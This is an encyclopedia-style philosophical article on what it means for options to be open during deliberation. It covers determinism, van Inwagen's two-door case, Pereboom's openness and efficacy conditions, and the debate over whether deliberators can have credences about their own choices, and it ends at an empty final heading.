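# The role of unsettled possibilities in deliberation and action

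## What it means for a choice to be unsettled

Deliberation is reasoning about which of several mutually exclusive options to take. It differs from prediction, which aims at finding out what one will do. While a person deliberates, several courses of action seem open to her, although she will take only one, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what that openness is. Perhaps the future really is undecided until she chooses. Perhaps she only believes that it is, or lacks the information that would show otherwise. Or perhaps the openness makes no difference, and she would act the same way without it. Most of this debate is in the philosophy of action and the literature on free will, but the same puzzle arises in decision theory and in computing, where a chess program picks a move by comparing it with others that it will never make.

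Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes a hiker who stops at a fork in the path to think about which branch to take. When a companion questions him, he replies that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses. He cannot yet tell which he will choose, because he has not made up his mind, and he is unaware of anything that will cause him to choose one over the other. As far as he can tell, the choice is up to him. Kapitan treats these as the replies of a normal deliberator, which seems fair, but "open" could mean at least four things in a conversation like this one.

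### Four senses of "open"

Going left is metaphysically open to the hiker if the past and the laws of nature together leave it undecided whether he goes left. The whole history of the world up to this moment, including the state of his brain, would then be consistent with his going either left or right. His replies to the companion are no evidence on this point, because people are unaware of many causes, and he may be unaware of one that settles his choice.

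Going left is epistemically open to an agent if nothing he believes or takes as settled rules it out. Kapitan's formula covers both epistemic and metaphysical openness. On this formula, a state of affairs P is contingent relative to a set of conditions S when neither P nor not-P is a consequence of S. The openness is metaphysical if S contains every condition that has held up to now, and epistemic if S contains only the agent's beliefs.

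Whether an option is open also depends on which beliefs the agent has in mind. In Kapitan's example, Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By two he is no longer thinking of this, and he starts to deliberate about playing golf at three. His stored beliefs rule golf out, but it is open to him in the sense that matters to his deliberation, because he is not taking the bowling as fixed. Kapitan therefore ties the condition to what the agent takes himself to believe, and does not require him to review everything he has ever concluded.

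An option may also be open in the sense that the hiker represents it, meaning that he has it in mind as something he might do and weighs it. He could turn back, or sit down and eat his lunch, and nothing he believes, and perhaps nothing in the past, rules out either. But neither has occurred to him, so neither plays any part in his reasoning. Kapitan makes a similar point about a student who deliberates over whether to study French or Arabic without considering the option of not studying French.

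Lastly, a choice can be open because the process that will produce it has not finished. Suppose the hiker has decided to take the shorter path, and his map shows the left branch in stretches of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.9 kilometres and the right branch in stretches of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3. The left branch is 4.4 kilometres long and the right is 4.7, whether or not he adds up the figures. Until he does, he has all the information he needs but not the answer. Someone weighing a fine view against a muddy track is also partway through a process, though there may be no answer already fixed for him to find.

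A choice can be settled in fact but unsettled for the person making it, and perhaps the reverse. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the hiker's birth, together with the laws of nature, may already fix that he goes left. Going right is then metaphysically closed, but it remains epistemically open to him, he has it in mind, and he has not finished deliberating. Kapitan describes what may be the reverse case. He believes that he will not fly to Copenhagen tomorrow, so he does not deliberate about it, although some emergency might yet call him there.

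Being able to do something if one chose is not enough to make it open either. Kapitan's Nadia knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. She also knows that it would give her a rash, she may dislike the taste, and she believes that these things will cause her not to choose it. So chocolate is no longer an option for her. An option can also be epistemically open but impossible. If a landslide has blocked the right branch out of sight, the hiker can still weigh going right because he doesn't know it is blocked, like a man who doesn't know that one of the two doors in his room is locked. A hiker who has decided to go left may keep thinking about the merits of the other path, perhaps to reassure himself. He still represents going right, but he has stopped deliberating about whether to do it.

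### Determinism, leeway and compatibilism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix every later event. Many writers on free will define it as the claim that a complete statement of the facts at one time and of the laws entails every truth about what happens afterwards. Steward reports in *What is Determinism?* that this has become more or less the standard definition, and argues that philosophers should give it up.

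The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which are often confused with it. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this, since the hiker's weighing of the paths may be among the causes of his going left. Determinism also does not make events predictable in practice. A reasoner within a deterministic world may lack the computing power to work out what comes next, so an outcome can be fixed while nobody is able to know it. Finally, even if it is already true that the hiker will go left, it does not follow that he must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers almost universally reject this inference because a statement can be true without being necessary.

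Leeway is the ability and opportunity to take more than one of the options one faces. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2026) sets out three readings of the experience that "I can do otherwise". On the incompatibilist reading, the agent could act differently with everything the same, including the past and the laws of nature. On the classical compatibilist reading, she would succeed in acting differently if she willed or tried to. On the epistemic reading, which is the weakest, her knowledge and beliefs have not ruled out the alternative. It hardly describes an ability, and the hiker facing the hidden landslide satisfies it.

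Compatibilism is the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism, and incompatibilism is the thesis that it is not. Neither is a claim about whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist who thinks that people have free will is a libertarian, and one who thinks that determinism is true and that people therefore lack free will is a hard determinist. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, warns that participants in the debate use such terms in different and possibly contradictory ways. For instance, many recent authors use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility. The older usage, about free will, is the relevant one for questions about deliberation.

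Psychologists and philosophers have tried to find out which kind of leeway ordinary people have in mind. Honma and colleagues describe a 2004 pilot study in which Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates who had not studied the philosophy of free will to imagine having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds said they meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as another consideration coming to mind. About a third meant that they could have done so with everything exactly the same.

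Deery and colleagues got the opposite result in 2013. Their participants chose between two charities, either in imagination or with real money at stake. After learning a definition of determinism, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that, if determinism were true, they could not really have chosen differently. The average was 5.60 for imagined choices and 5.78 for real ones. In a further experiment, participants picked one of two buttons, one of which carried a five-cent bonus. They again judged that their feeling of leeway conflicted with determinism (5.34), but that their uncertainty did not (2.66), which suggests that people do not experience leeway as mere ignorance. However, the statement about uncertainty concerned which button carried the bonus, not which button the participant would press, so it did not test the kind of ignorance that Kapitan's hiker reports. Honma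 and colleagues add that participants had to recall their experience after a lesson on determinism, which may have affected the memory, and that a person could pass the true-or-false comprehension test by guessing.

### Aristotle and Kant

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what they can bring about by their own efforts. Nobody deliberates about eternal things, such as the incommensurability of the diagonal and the side of a square, or about the solstices or the finding of treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Aristotle added that deliberation deals with matters in which the outcome is obscure and with matters in which it is indeterminate. The first condition is epistemic and the second appears to be metaphysical, but he did not explain how they are related.

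He also left it unclear whether a person's character and circumstances wholly determine each choice she makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) recounts how later thinkers took opposite sides. The Stoic Chrysippus held that causes determine every choice, and that an action is still up to the agent when it results from her own choosing rather than outside compulsion. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, replied that a free agent can still either act or not act, given all the factors that shape her choice. Many scholars regard him as the first clear libertarian.

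In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claimed that practical reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independent of foreign influences, and that a rational being's will can be its own only under the idea of freedom. This claim is about what a rational being has to assume in order to act, so Kant could make it without proving that anyone is free. On one common interpretation, she has to assume that nothing yet determines her choice. Kapitan accepts that deliberators presume themselves free but denies that this requires them to presume their choices are not yet determined.

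### What the openness might be doing

Libertarians give the most demanding answer, that the past must not already fix what the person will do. On their view, if the past fixes that the hiker goes left, his deliberation rests on the false belief that he can go right. Hector-Neri Castañeda, whom Kapitan quotes, called such a universe ugly because people in it would be condemned to presuppose a falsehood whenever they think about what to do.

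Compatibilists can answer that the hiker need only believe that his options are open, or need only not disbelieve it. These requirements differ for a hiker who is a determinist. He believes that something already determines whatever he will do, but he does not believe this of going left in particular, or of going right. If deliberation requires only that he lack such a belief about each option, he meets the requirement. If it requires him to believe that each option is still undetermined, he contradicts himself, because he will take one of those options. Kapitan suspects that the stronger requirement appeals to people partly because the phrase "he does not believe" can mean either that he lacks a belief or that he actively disbelieves something.

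Openness may also be a useful kind of ignorance. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) considers Tamsin, who is choosing between going to bed and staying up to read. On what Fernandes calls an ignorance account, which draws on Kapitan and Isaac Levi, Tamsin seems free partly because her evidence leaves open what she will decide. If she believed a reliable report that she would go to bed, she could no longer deliberate about it. A planning theory of agency, such as Michael Bratman's, can give this ignorance a purpose. On such a theory, forming an intention settles a question so that the agent can build further plans on the answer, which requires that the question was unsettled beforehand.

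In algorithmic accounts, openness is a feature of the decision procedure. An option is open when the agent, whether a person or a program, represents it, works out what would follow from it and compares it with the others. All of this can happen in a deterministic process.

The remaining answer is that openness is a by-product with no role of its own. This suits some versions of the causal theory of action, in which beliefs, desires and intentions cause what a person does, and a feeling of openness may accompany those causes without being one of them. David Velleman comes close to this view. He takes a decision to be a belief about what one will do that makes itself true, so Tamsin would be right whichever belief she formed. On his view, she is therefore licensed to believe either, and people mistake this licence for a metaphysical possibility of doing either. The self-fulfilling belief still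 helps cause the action, and only the metaphysical openness is an illusion. Fernandes doubts that the licence exists. A child whose mother buys whatever he expects for Christmas is not justified in expecting a toy bear just because the expectation would come true.

The answers do not pair neatly with theories. Kapitan's own view is both a compatibilist account and an ignorance account. To choose among the answers, one has to ask of each case whether anything is open and in which sense, whether the agent must take it to be open, and whether the openness helps explain what she does. Answering "no" to one of these questions does not require answering "no" to the others. Suppose again that determinism is true and that the hiker is adding up the distances on his map. Nothing about his choice is metaphysically open, but he has to treat the question as unsettled, or he would have no reason to do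 the sum. The comparison of 4.4 kilometres with 4.7 explains why he goes left, since he would have gone right if the total for the right branch had been 4.0. It is harder to tell whether his feeling that the choice was up to him contributed anything.

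## A room with two doors, one of them locked

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is unlocked and that the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks the reader to imagine the man deliberating about which door to leave by, and expects the reader to be unable to do so. The man can look for scratches around the keyholes or work out which door to try first, but he cannot sensibly decide to leave by the left door when, for all he knows, it is locked.

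Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that something would be wrong with the man's deliberation, but they disagree about why. Dana Nelkin, quoted in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020), thinks he could deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open. Van Inwagen's explanation is that nobody can deliberate about an act unless he believes that it is possible for him to perform it, and the man does not believe this of both doors. Van Inwagen thought that every philosopher who had considered deliberation agreed that this belief is necessary. Levy argues in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* that van Inwagen and his many followers are mistaken.

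### From the room to determinism

A believer in determinism seems to be in the same position whenever she faces a choice. Suppose she is wondering whether to walk to work or take the bus. She thinks the past and the laws of nature already fix which she will do, so one option is closed to her, and she doesn't know which. If the man in the room cannot deliberate about which door to use, it seems she cannot deliberate about how to get to work, or about anything else.

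Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and van Inwagen are the best-known defenders of this conclusion. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, recounts Taylor's example of a soldier who knows that his superiors have posted the day's order about carrying arms and that he must obey it, but does not know what the order is. Taylor held that the soldier cannot deliberate about whether to arm himself. He also argued that a deliberator must believe her choice is up to her, and that she could not believe this if she thought earlier conditions outside her control would produce it. Van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will contradict their own theory every time they act deliberately.

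Ginet argues that a deliberator must believe her choice is effective, and that determinism makes every choice ineffective. Kapitan replies that "effective" could mean two things. If a choice is effective when it is essential to bringing about the action, a determinist can believe her choices are effective, because a determined choice can still be essential. If only an undetermined choice counts as effective, Ginet still has to show that deliberators believe their choices are effective in that sense.

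Applying the two-door case to determinism also requires assuming that determinism removes leeway. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a determinist who is also a compatibilist does not think the bus is closed to her. Her deliberation can be rational even if compatibilism is false, since rational people can hold false beliefs. The ancient physician Galen could rationally deliberate about bleeding a patient because he wrongly believed it might help. Cohen avoids this complication by stipulating that a rational deliberator has no false belief about whether determinism leaves people able to do otherwise. Chevarie-Cossette prefers to ask about the leeway sceptic, who believes, for whatever reason, that she never has real alternatives. A determinist resembles the man in the room only if she is also a leeway sceptic.

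### Closed without the agent's knowledge

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke describes a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see. The man wakes, is glad of the company and stays. Locke held that he stays willingly although he is not free to leave. The man can also deliberate about staying. He might remember an appointment, weigh it against the conversation and decide to miss it without ever trying the door. The only fault in his reasoning would be his assumption that the door is unlocked.

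Suppose that both doors in van Inwagen's room are in fact unlocked. Unlike Locke's man, the man there can leave, and by either door, but he still cannot deliberate about which one to use. It seems, then, that a lock affects deliberation only through what the deliberator believes about it, since he can deliberate about an option that is not real, and a real option does not help him if he believes it may be blocked. A libertarian such as Helen Steward, for whom an action must settle something the past left undecided, can answer that Locke's man still has other alternatives. He can get up and try the handle, or at least decide to.

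In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a case meant to remove these alternatives too. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and will interfere with Jones's brain only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible although he could not have done otherwise, and so rejected the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided.

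David Widerker, Robert Kane and Ginet objected that Black has to rely on some earlier sign of what Jones will decide. If that sign guarantees the decision, something has already determined Jones's choice, and an incompatibilist will not grant that he is responsible. If it does not, Jones could give the sign and still decide the other way, so he had an alternative. John Martin Fischer defends the deterministic version. He concedes that the example alone cannot prove that Jones is responsible. He uses it to show that the mere lack of alternatives does not excuse Jones, and a separate argument then has to show that determinism does not excuse him in some other way.

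This dispute matters less for deliberation than for blame. Even if something determined Jones's decision, he still reached it by weighing his reasons, and a philosopher can deny that he is responsible while accepting that he deliberated. He could deliberate because he had never heard of Black. If he learned that Black would prevent one of the two decisions, but not which one, his situation would be much more like that of the man with the two doors.

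### Openness and efficacy

Kapitan explains the two-door case without requiring anyone to believe in undetermined choices. On his account, a deliberator presumes that each option is contingent relative to what she takes herself to believe, and that it is efficacious, meaning that she would take it if and only if she chose to. The man in the room can presume contingency, since his beliefs leave open which door he will leave by. He cannot presume efficacy for both doors, because he thinks that one of them would stay shut whatever he chose. In Kapitan's simpler example of the same failure, a man knows that the only door of his room will either fly open at eleven o'clock or stay locked. He cannot deliberate about whether to open it at eleven because his choice has no effect on whether it opens.

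Kapitan returns to Nadia to show that a belief in closed options need not have this effect. Nadia has ruled out chocolate ice cream and has 32 flavours left. She believes an astrologer who says it is already determined that she will not choose a particular one of them, but she doesn't know which. On van Inwagen's explanation, her deliberation is pointless and she should go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia has likes and dislikes, will get whatever she chooses, and will choose only if she makes an effort.

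The example is persuasive, but it is an easier case than the determinist's. The astrologer's prediction rules out one of the 32 flavours, whereas determinism would rule out 31. Kapitan claims that Nadia could still deliberate if she were a complete determinist, though he admits that intuitions clash here and that experimental psychology may have to settle the question.

Derk Pereboom developed a similar pair of conditions, which Caruso adopts from his *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). The epistemic openness condition is that an agent deliberates rationally among distinct actions A1 to An only if, for each action Ai:

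- she is not certain that she will do Ai, and not certain that she will not; and
- either (a) her doing Ai is consistent with everything that is settled for her in the context, or (b) it is inconsistent with some of this but she does not believe that it is.

A proposition is settled for an agent when she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it. Clause (b) allows for people who overlook what their beliefs rule out, as Kapitan's Mr Hawkins does. Isaac Levi's account of choice similarly requires ignorance.

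Under the efficacy condition, an agent rationally deliberates about whether to do A1 or A2 only if she believes that, if her deliberation led her to judge A1 best, she would under normal conditions do A1 on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about A2. Chevarie-Cossette suggests replacing "judge best" with "choose", because people also have to choose between options they judge equally good.

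The man in the room satisfies the epistemic openness condition. He is not certain that he will leave by the left door or that he won't, and the same is true of the right. Nothing settled for him is inconsistent with his leaving by either. Since he still cannot rationally deliberate about which door to leave by, epistemic openness is not enough. He fails the efficacy condition, which requires him to believe both of these conditionals:

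- If I judged it best to leave by the left door, I would leave by it.
- If I judged it best to leave by the right door, I would leave by it.

He believes that one door is impassable, so he must think that one of these conditionals is false.

The determinist on her way to work can accept that she would walk if she judged walking best, and that she would take the bus if she judged that best. Both can be true even though she will make only one of these judgements, just as a thermostat would turn the heating on if the room were cold and off if it were warm, even when the weather has already fixed the temperature. Determinism closes one of her options by fixing what she will judge, whereas a lock closes a door whatever anyone judges. This difference explains why the determinist can deliberate and the man cannot, without assuming that she believes in leeway.

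Caruso adds an argument modeled on G. E. Moore's claim to prove that the external world exists by holding up his hands. Caruso writes that he rationally deliberated that morning about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He is surer of this than of any philosophical argument against it. Opponents can accept that he chose his clothes while believing in determinism but deny that he did so rationally. *Determinist deliberations*, by Levy, describes their charge that determinists who deliberate hold inconsistent beliefs, because their deliberation manifests a belief that determinism is false. Pereboom's two conditions answer this charge better because they give a consistent account of what the determinist believes about her options.

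### Betty and the neuroscientists

The efficacy condition applies only "under normal conditions" because people sometimes judge one thing best and do another. A millionaire can deliberate about how much to give to charity while suspecting she will give less than she should. Cohen's counterexample relies on this qualification. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) also concludes that Pereboom cannot explain how cases in which deliberation is irrational differ from those he considers acceptable.

 

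Cohen's deliberator, Betty, has two buttons in front of her. Pressing the left one would give her $1,000 to help with her debts. Pressing the right one would send the money to Oxfam to help people much poorer than she is. She believes that neuroscientists have already tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and that while she deliberates they will make her choose it by briefly strengthening or weakening her egoism. She doesn't know which they will do. They will not alter her judgement about what she has most reason to do, but that judgement will make no difference. If they strengthen her egoism, she will press left even if she judges it best to donate the money, and if they weaken it, she will press right even if she judges it best to keep the money.

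Betty satisfies the epistemic openness condition because she has no idea which button she will press. According to Cohen, she also satisfies the efficacy condition, because she believes that she would act on her judgement under normal conditions, even though she thinks today's conditions are not normal. Yet Cohen holds that she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press. Nelkin, who thinks that determinists can deliberate, has the same intuition about a similar case.

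Cohen supports the intuition with a principle about causal influence. Suppose an agent believes that someone else will do one of two things, that she cannot influence which, and that one guarantees a certain event while the other rules it out. Then she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. For instance, suppose Alex is watching billiards on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball goes in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball goes in. Alex cannot deliberate about which ball to permit into the pocket. Similarly, Betty cannot influence the coin toss, and its result guarantees which button she presses.

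Cohen then moves towards ordinary determinism in three steps. In the next case, Betty believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life to press one of the buttons. Then she believes that her community's training practices determined which button she will press, and finally that the past and the laws of nature determine it. Cohen finds no relevant difference between successive cases, so he concludes that if Betty cannot deliberate in the first, she cannot deliberate as an ordinary determinist either. He modelled the sequence on Pereboom's own argument that determinism rules out moral responsibility, and he claims that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail.

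Caruso argues in the opposite direction, starting from the premise that an ordinary determinist can deliberate. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, Betty can deliberate too, even when she expects the neuroscientists to interfere. Alex is different because nothing he decides contributes to the shot. Betty presses a button because she decides to, whatever caused that decision, and Caruso thinks deliberation requires no more control than this. He thinks deserving blame does require more, so he can accept Pereboom's argument about responsibility and reject Cohen's about deliberation. Cohen anticipates that someone might exempt the agent's own decisions from his principle. He calls this exception ad hoc but concedes that his opponents will disagree.

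The exception seems reasonable, since an agent's own decisions are what she deliberates about. But Caruso's defence of Betty is less convincing. Betty knows that her judgement about the money will not affect which button she presses, so it is hard to see why she should weigh the reasons. A determinist could instead distinguish the cases by requiring a deliberator to believe that, under the actual conditions, what she does will largely depend on what she judges best. Betty and the man in the room do not believe this, but the woman choosing between walking and the bus does. Cohen considers a weaker version, which requires only a belief that she *might* act on her judgement, and argues that Betty meets it. He also argues that the change in her egoism is part of her deliberation, wherever it comes from. Even so, weighing reasons would not affect which button she presses.

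### Deciding without believing in leeway

Chevarie-Cossette thinks both sides require too much of deliberators. His example is James, who is deciding whether to go to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James hasn't checked the roads. He has no belief about whether either is blocked, but he assumes for practical purposes that both are clear, which is reasonable because he has no evidence that they aren't. If deliberation required a belief that each option is available, James would be irrational. He would also fail Pereboom's efficacy condition, since he doesn't believe he would get through on whichever street he chose.

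The requirements should therefore specify only what an agent must not believe. To deliberate rationally between two options, she must not believe that one of them is closed to her, even if she has no belief about which one it is. She need not believe that both are open, so people with no opinion about leeway meet the requirement, and only those who deny that they have leeway fail it. Chevarie-Cossette revises the efficacy condition in the same way, so that the agent need only lack the belief that one of her decisions would fail to produce the action.

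Either revised condition explains the man with the two doors, who believes both that an option is closed and that a decision to take it would fail. Only the condition about closed options excludes the leeway sceptic. To show that she really is irrational, Chevarie-Cossette argues from what it takes to make a decision:

1. If a leeway sceptic can rationally deliberate about whether to do A or B, she can rationally decide to do A or to do B.
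2. If she can rationally decide this, she does not believe that A or B is something she cannot do, not knowing which, unless "can" has a merely conditional or dispositional meaning, such as "would if she decided to".
3. If "can" does have such a meaning, leeway scepticism is false.

Leeway sceptics therefore cannot deliberate rationally unless their scepticism is false. The first premise rests on the idea that deliberation aims at a decision. The third premise is true because people often would have done otherwise if they had decided to. Chevarie-Cossette would not have written his paper if he had decided against it, so he could have done otherwise in the conditional sense of "could".

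Most of the argument therefore depends on the second premise. Chevarie-Cossette starts from how odd it is to announce "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". Decisions and promises help people to plan and coordinate, and nobody can plan around an action that the agent believes is impossible. He thinks the same problem remains when she believes only that one of two actions is impossible. Someone with a hundred options can still decide rationally if she knows that one is blocked but not which, but she cannot if she knows that only one is open and not which. Chevarie-Cossette thinks the case of two options is more like the Latter. If he is wrong, he adds, the sceptic's inability to deliberate may arise only when she has enough options.

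Chevarie-Cossette's sceptic, Skye, is deciding whether to run or swim. The man in the room could at least deliberate about which door to try, but Skye cannot settle for deliberating about what to try, because she believes that she cannot try otherwise either. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will and infer that running was the open option. Chevarie-Cossette replies that, until she makes that prediction, she has still decided to do something that she thinks she may well be unable to do.

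Desperate people seem to be counterexamples. A hiker whose hand is trapped under a boulder may have to consider cutting it off while believing that he can't go through with it. Chevarie-Cossette answers that the hiker may be deciding on something smaller, such as the first cut, or that with his life at stake he should not be so sure that the rest is impossible. It may also be rational for him to deliberate because of what he stands to gain, even though his reasoning is faulty. None of these answers would make deliberation generally safe for Skye, who faces the difficulty every time she chooses.

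The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with blocked options. Suppose a man faces a hundred doors, all equally likely to be locked. If one is locked, the door he decides on has a 99 per cent chance of opening. If only one is unlocked, the chance is 1 per cent, and with two doors, one of them locked, it is 50 per cent. These figures measure how likely he is to carry out his decision, which is what matters for planning.

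For a leeway sceptic, the number of closed options does not affect the chance that she will do what she decides to do. If Skye had a hundred activities to choose from, she would believe that 99 were closed, and before deciding she might give running only a 1 per cent chance of being the open one. But if she decided to run, she would almost certainly run, so her decision would be as useful for planning as anyone else's, and a friend could rely on meeting her at the park.

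Chevarie-Cossette answers that this defence commits Skye to the conditional meaning of "can", which makes her scepticism false. However, Skye can believe that she would swim if she decided to without believing that this is enough for leeway. He calls it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom, since people most clearly exercise their freedom when they deliberate. But his own account of decisions gives her a reason to separate the two senses, because a plan needs only a reliable connection between deciding and acting.

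He has a better case against decisions that the sceptic doubts she will carry out. Suppose Skye, a sceptic, decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go. Someone who believes in leeway can have the same suspicion and still believe that she is able to go, but Skye has to suspect that she is unable to go. While she does, she keeps a decision that she thinks may be impossible to carry out.

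## Betting on which wine one will order

Skye, the sceptic who has decided to visit her mother, suspects that she won't go. Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone can hold an opinion like this about a choice she is still making. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. On her way to the restaurant, she may have thought it two-thirds likely that she would order red, and her friends may still think so. Several philosophers hold that she cannot rationally think so herself once she starts to deliberate.

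A credence is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. An act credence is an agent's credence that she will perform an action she is now deliberating about. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses about act credences. On the weak thesis, a deliberator gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, so the diner cannot be certain whether she will order red. On the strong thesis, she gives her options no probabilities at all.

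The weak thesis is close to Pereboom's openness condition, and many writers accept some version of it. The strong thesis is more surprising, because someone who is unsure what will happen can usually say roughly how unsure she is. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in the 1970s. Levi (2007) defends both in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and most people know the two theses by that title.

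The strong thesis would cause trouble for some theories of rational choice. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the probabilities of its consequences given the act. The usual formula for these probabilities divides by the probability of the act itself:

P(headache given red) = P(headache and red) / P(red)

If the diner has no credence in ordering red, the right-hand side is undefined. But she can surely believe that red wine would give her a headache one time in five. Spohn therefore suggested that she could have the conditional probability without a probability for the act, and Hájek has long argued on other grounds that conditional probabilities are basic. Game theory may be harder to repair, because Robert Aumann defends correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate their choices through a signal, by giving each player probabilities for everyone's actions,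 including her own. Rabinowicz does not know whether Aumann's results could hold without probabilities for one's own actions.

### Two bets at the same odds

Spohn and Levi connect credences with betting, as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s. A bet has a price, which the bettor pays whatever happens, and a prize, which she receives if she wins. Suppose someone is just as willing to buy as to sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach that is also her credence in rain. The size of the bet should make no difference, so anyone who thinks rain more than 50 per cent likely should buy a bet on rain that costs 3 and pays 6, and also one that costs 1 and pays 2.

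Spohn argued that this method fails for bets on one's own actions. Suppose red wine is worth 10 to the diner and white is worth 12, in units that also measure her winnings. Someone offers her a bet on red that costs 3 and pays 6. The net gain of 3 would make red worth 13, more than white, so she takes the bet and orders red. A bet that cost 1 and paid 2 would make red worth only 11, so she would decline it and order white.

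She accepts one bet and refuses the other, although the odds are the same. She would even accept a bet that cost 30 and paid 33, because this also makes red worth 13. Her choice depends on the difference between prize and price, whereas a betting rate is the ratio of price to prize. So she has no betting rate for ordering red and, if credences are betting rates, no credence that she will order it.

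Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the diner is certain to order red once she has bet on it. If she has any doubt, the price of the bet matters as well as the gain. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she would order white anyway, out of habit. With the bet that costs 30, she has a 95 per cent chance of getting 13 and a 5 per cent chance of getting 12 minus 30, an average of 11.45. She would do better to refuse the bet and order white, which is worth 12 to her. With the bet that costs 3, the average is 12.8, so she should accept.

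Spohn could reply that a rational diner has no such doubt. But if she is certain that she always takes the option she values most, and knows that she values white more, then she is certain, before anyone offers her a bet, that she will order white. The weak thesis rules out this certainty. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then require the weak thesis to be false, which, as Rabinowicz remarks, Spohn surely did not intend.

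Rabinowicz therefore constructs a better version of the argument that does not assume certainty. Before the offer, the diner thinks she is unlikely to order red. When someone offers her the bet that would make red worth 13, she expects to take it and then order red, so the offer makes red likely and changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

But this also happens with actions she is not deliberating about. A large enough bet on her ordering red next Friday would make her more likely to order it then, yet hardly anyone would conclude that people cannot have credences about next Friday. Supposing that she forgets the bet as soon as she places it avoids this problem, because the bet then gives her no motive on Friday. However, if she has to choose the bet and the wine at the same moment, she has no time to forget. The repaired argument therefore shows that ordinary bets cannot measure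 act credences.

Rabinowicz accepts this but denies that it shows there are no act credences to measure. Hájek gives an example unrelated to deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would expect to lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. He still has a credence about falling asleep when there is no bet.

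### Choosing the wine and the bet together

In Levi's argument, the bet and the wine are parts of one decision. Suppose the bet is on white, which the diner prefers, and that it costs 5 and pays 6. She now has four options, worth the following amounts:

| | Take the bet on white | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Order white | 13 | 12 |
| Order red | 5 | 10 |

At any price below 6, she does best by taking the bet and ordering white, because she can make sure that she wins. The most she would pay is 6, so her betting rate for white is 6/6, or 1. If this is her credence, she is certain that she will order white, and by the weak thesis red is no longer one of her options.

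Levi sees no contradiction in this result, but he thinks it would make theories of rational choice pointless. An agent is supposed to use such a theory to decide which of her options to reject. If she is always certain that she will reject the worse ones, they do not count as options, and she has no use for the theory. To avoid this, he rules out credences about current options when those credences also fix betting rates.

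Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them by itself. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner may be willing to order white and pay 6 for the bet, but she should not pay 6 for the bet alone if she has any doubt that she will order white. On this view, only the price she would pay for the bet alone shows how confident she is.

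Levi answers that the diner cannot have this doubt, because ordering white with the bet is one of her options and she must believe that she would carry out whichever option she chose. Someone who considers the bet by itself is treating the wine as outside her control, and so is no longer deliberating about it. This seems right about the combined decision, but it also means that her willingness to pay 6 comes from her control over the result and does not measure how likely she thought white was before she chose. Levi agrees that the rate would not reveal a degree of belief, and says he always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that betting rates and credences coincide.

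Hájek also objects that, even if that assumption were correct, a diner may be certain that she will choose the better wine while still working out which one is better. Until she has worked it out, she might choose either wine, as far as she knows. An ideally rational agent might see the answer at once, but then she would not need to deliberate.

Rabinowicz also describes an unusual kind of bet that could measure act credences. The diner agrees to a price and a prize before she knows whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, and she has no idea which is more likely. The agreement gives her no motive to order either wine. Suppose her credence in ordering red is 0.3 and the prize is 10. She would lose 1 on average as the buyer at a price of 4, or as the seller at a price of 2. A price of 3 is the only one at which she would lose nothing on average in either position. If she judges the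 agreement by the worse of its two average results, she will accept only that price, which reveals her credence.

Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little, and that the result depends on the rule the agent uses. Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty would require her to refuse the agreement. Still, the case shows that act credences could meet a requirement that credences have some connection with betting.

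### Whether act credences have any use

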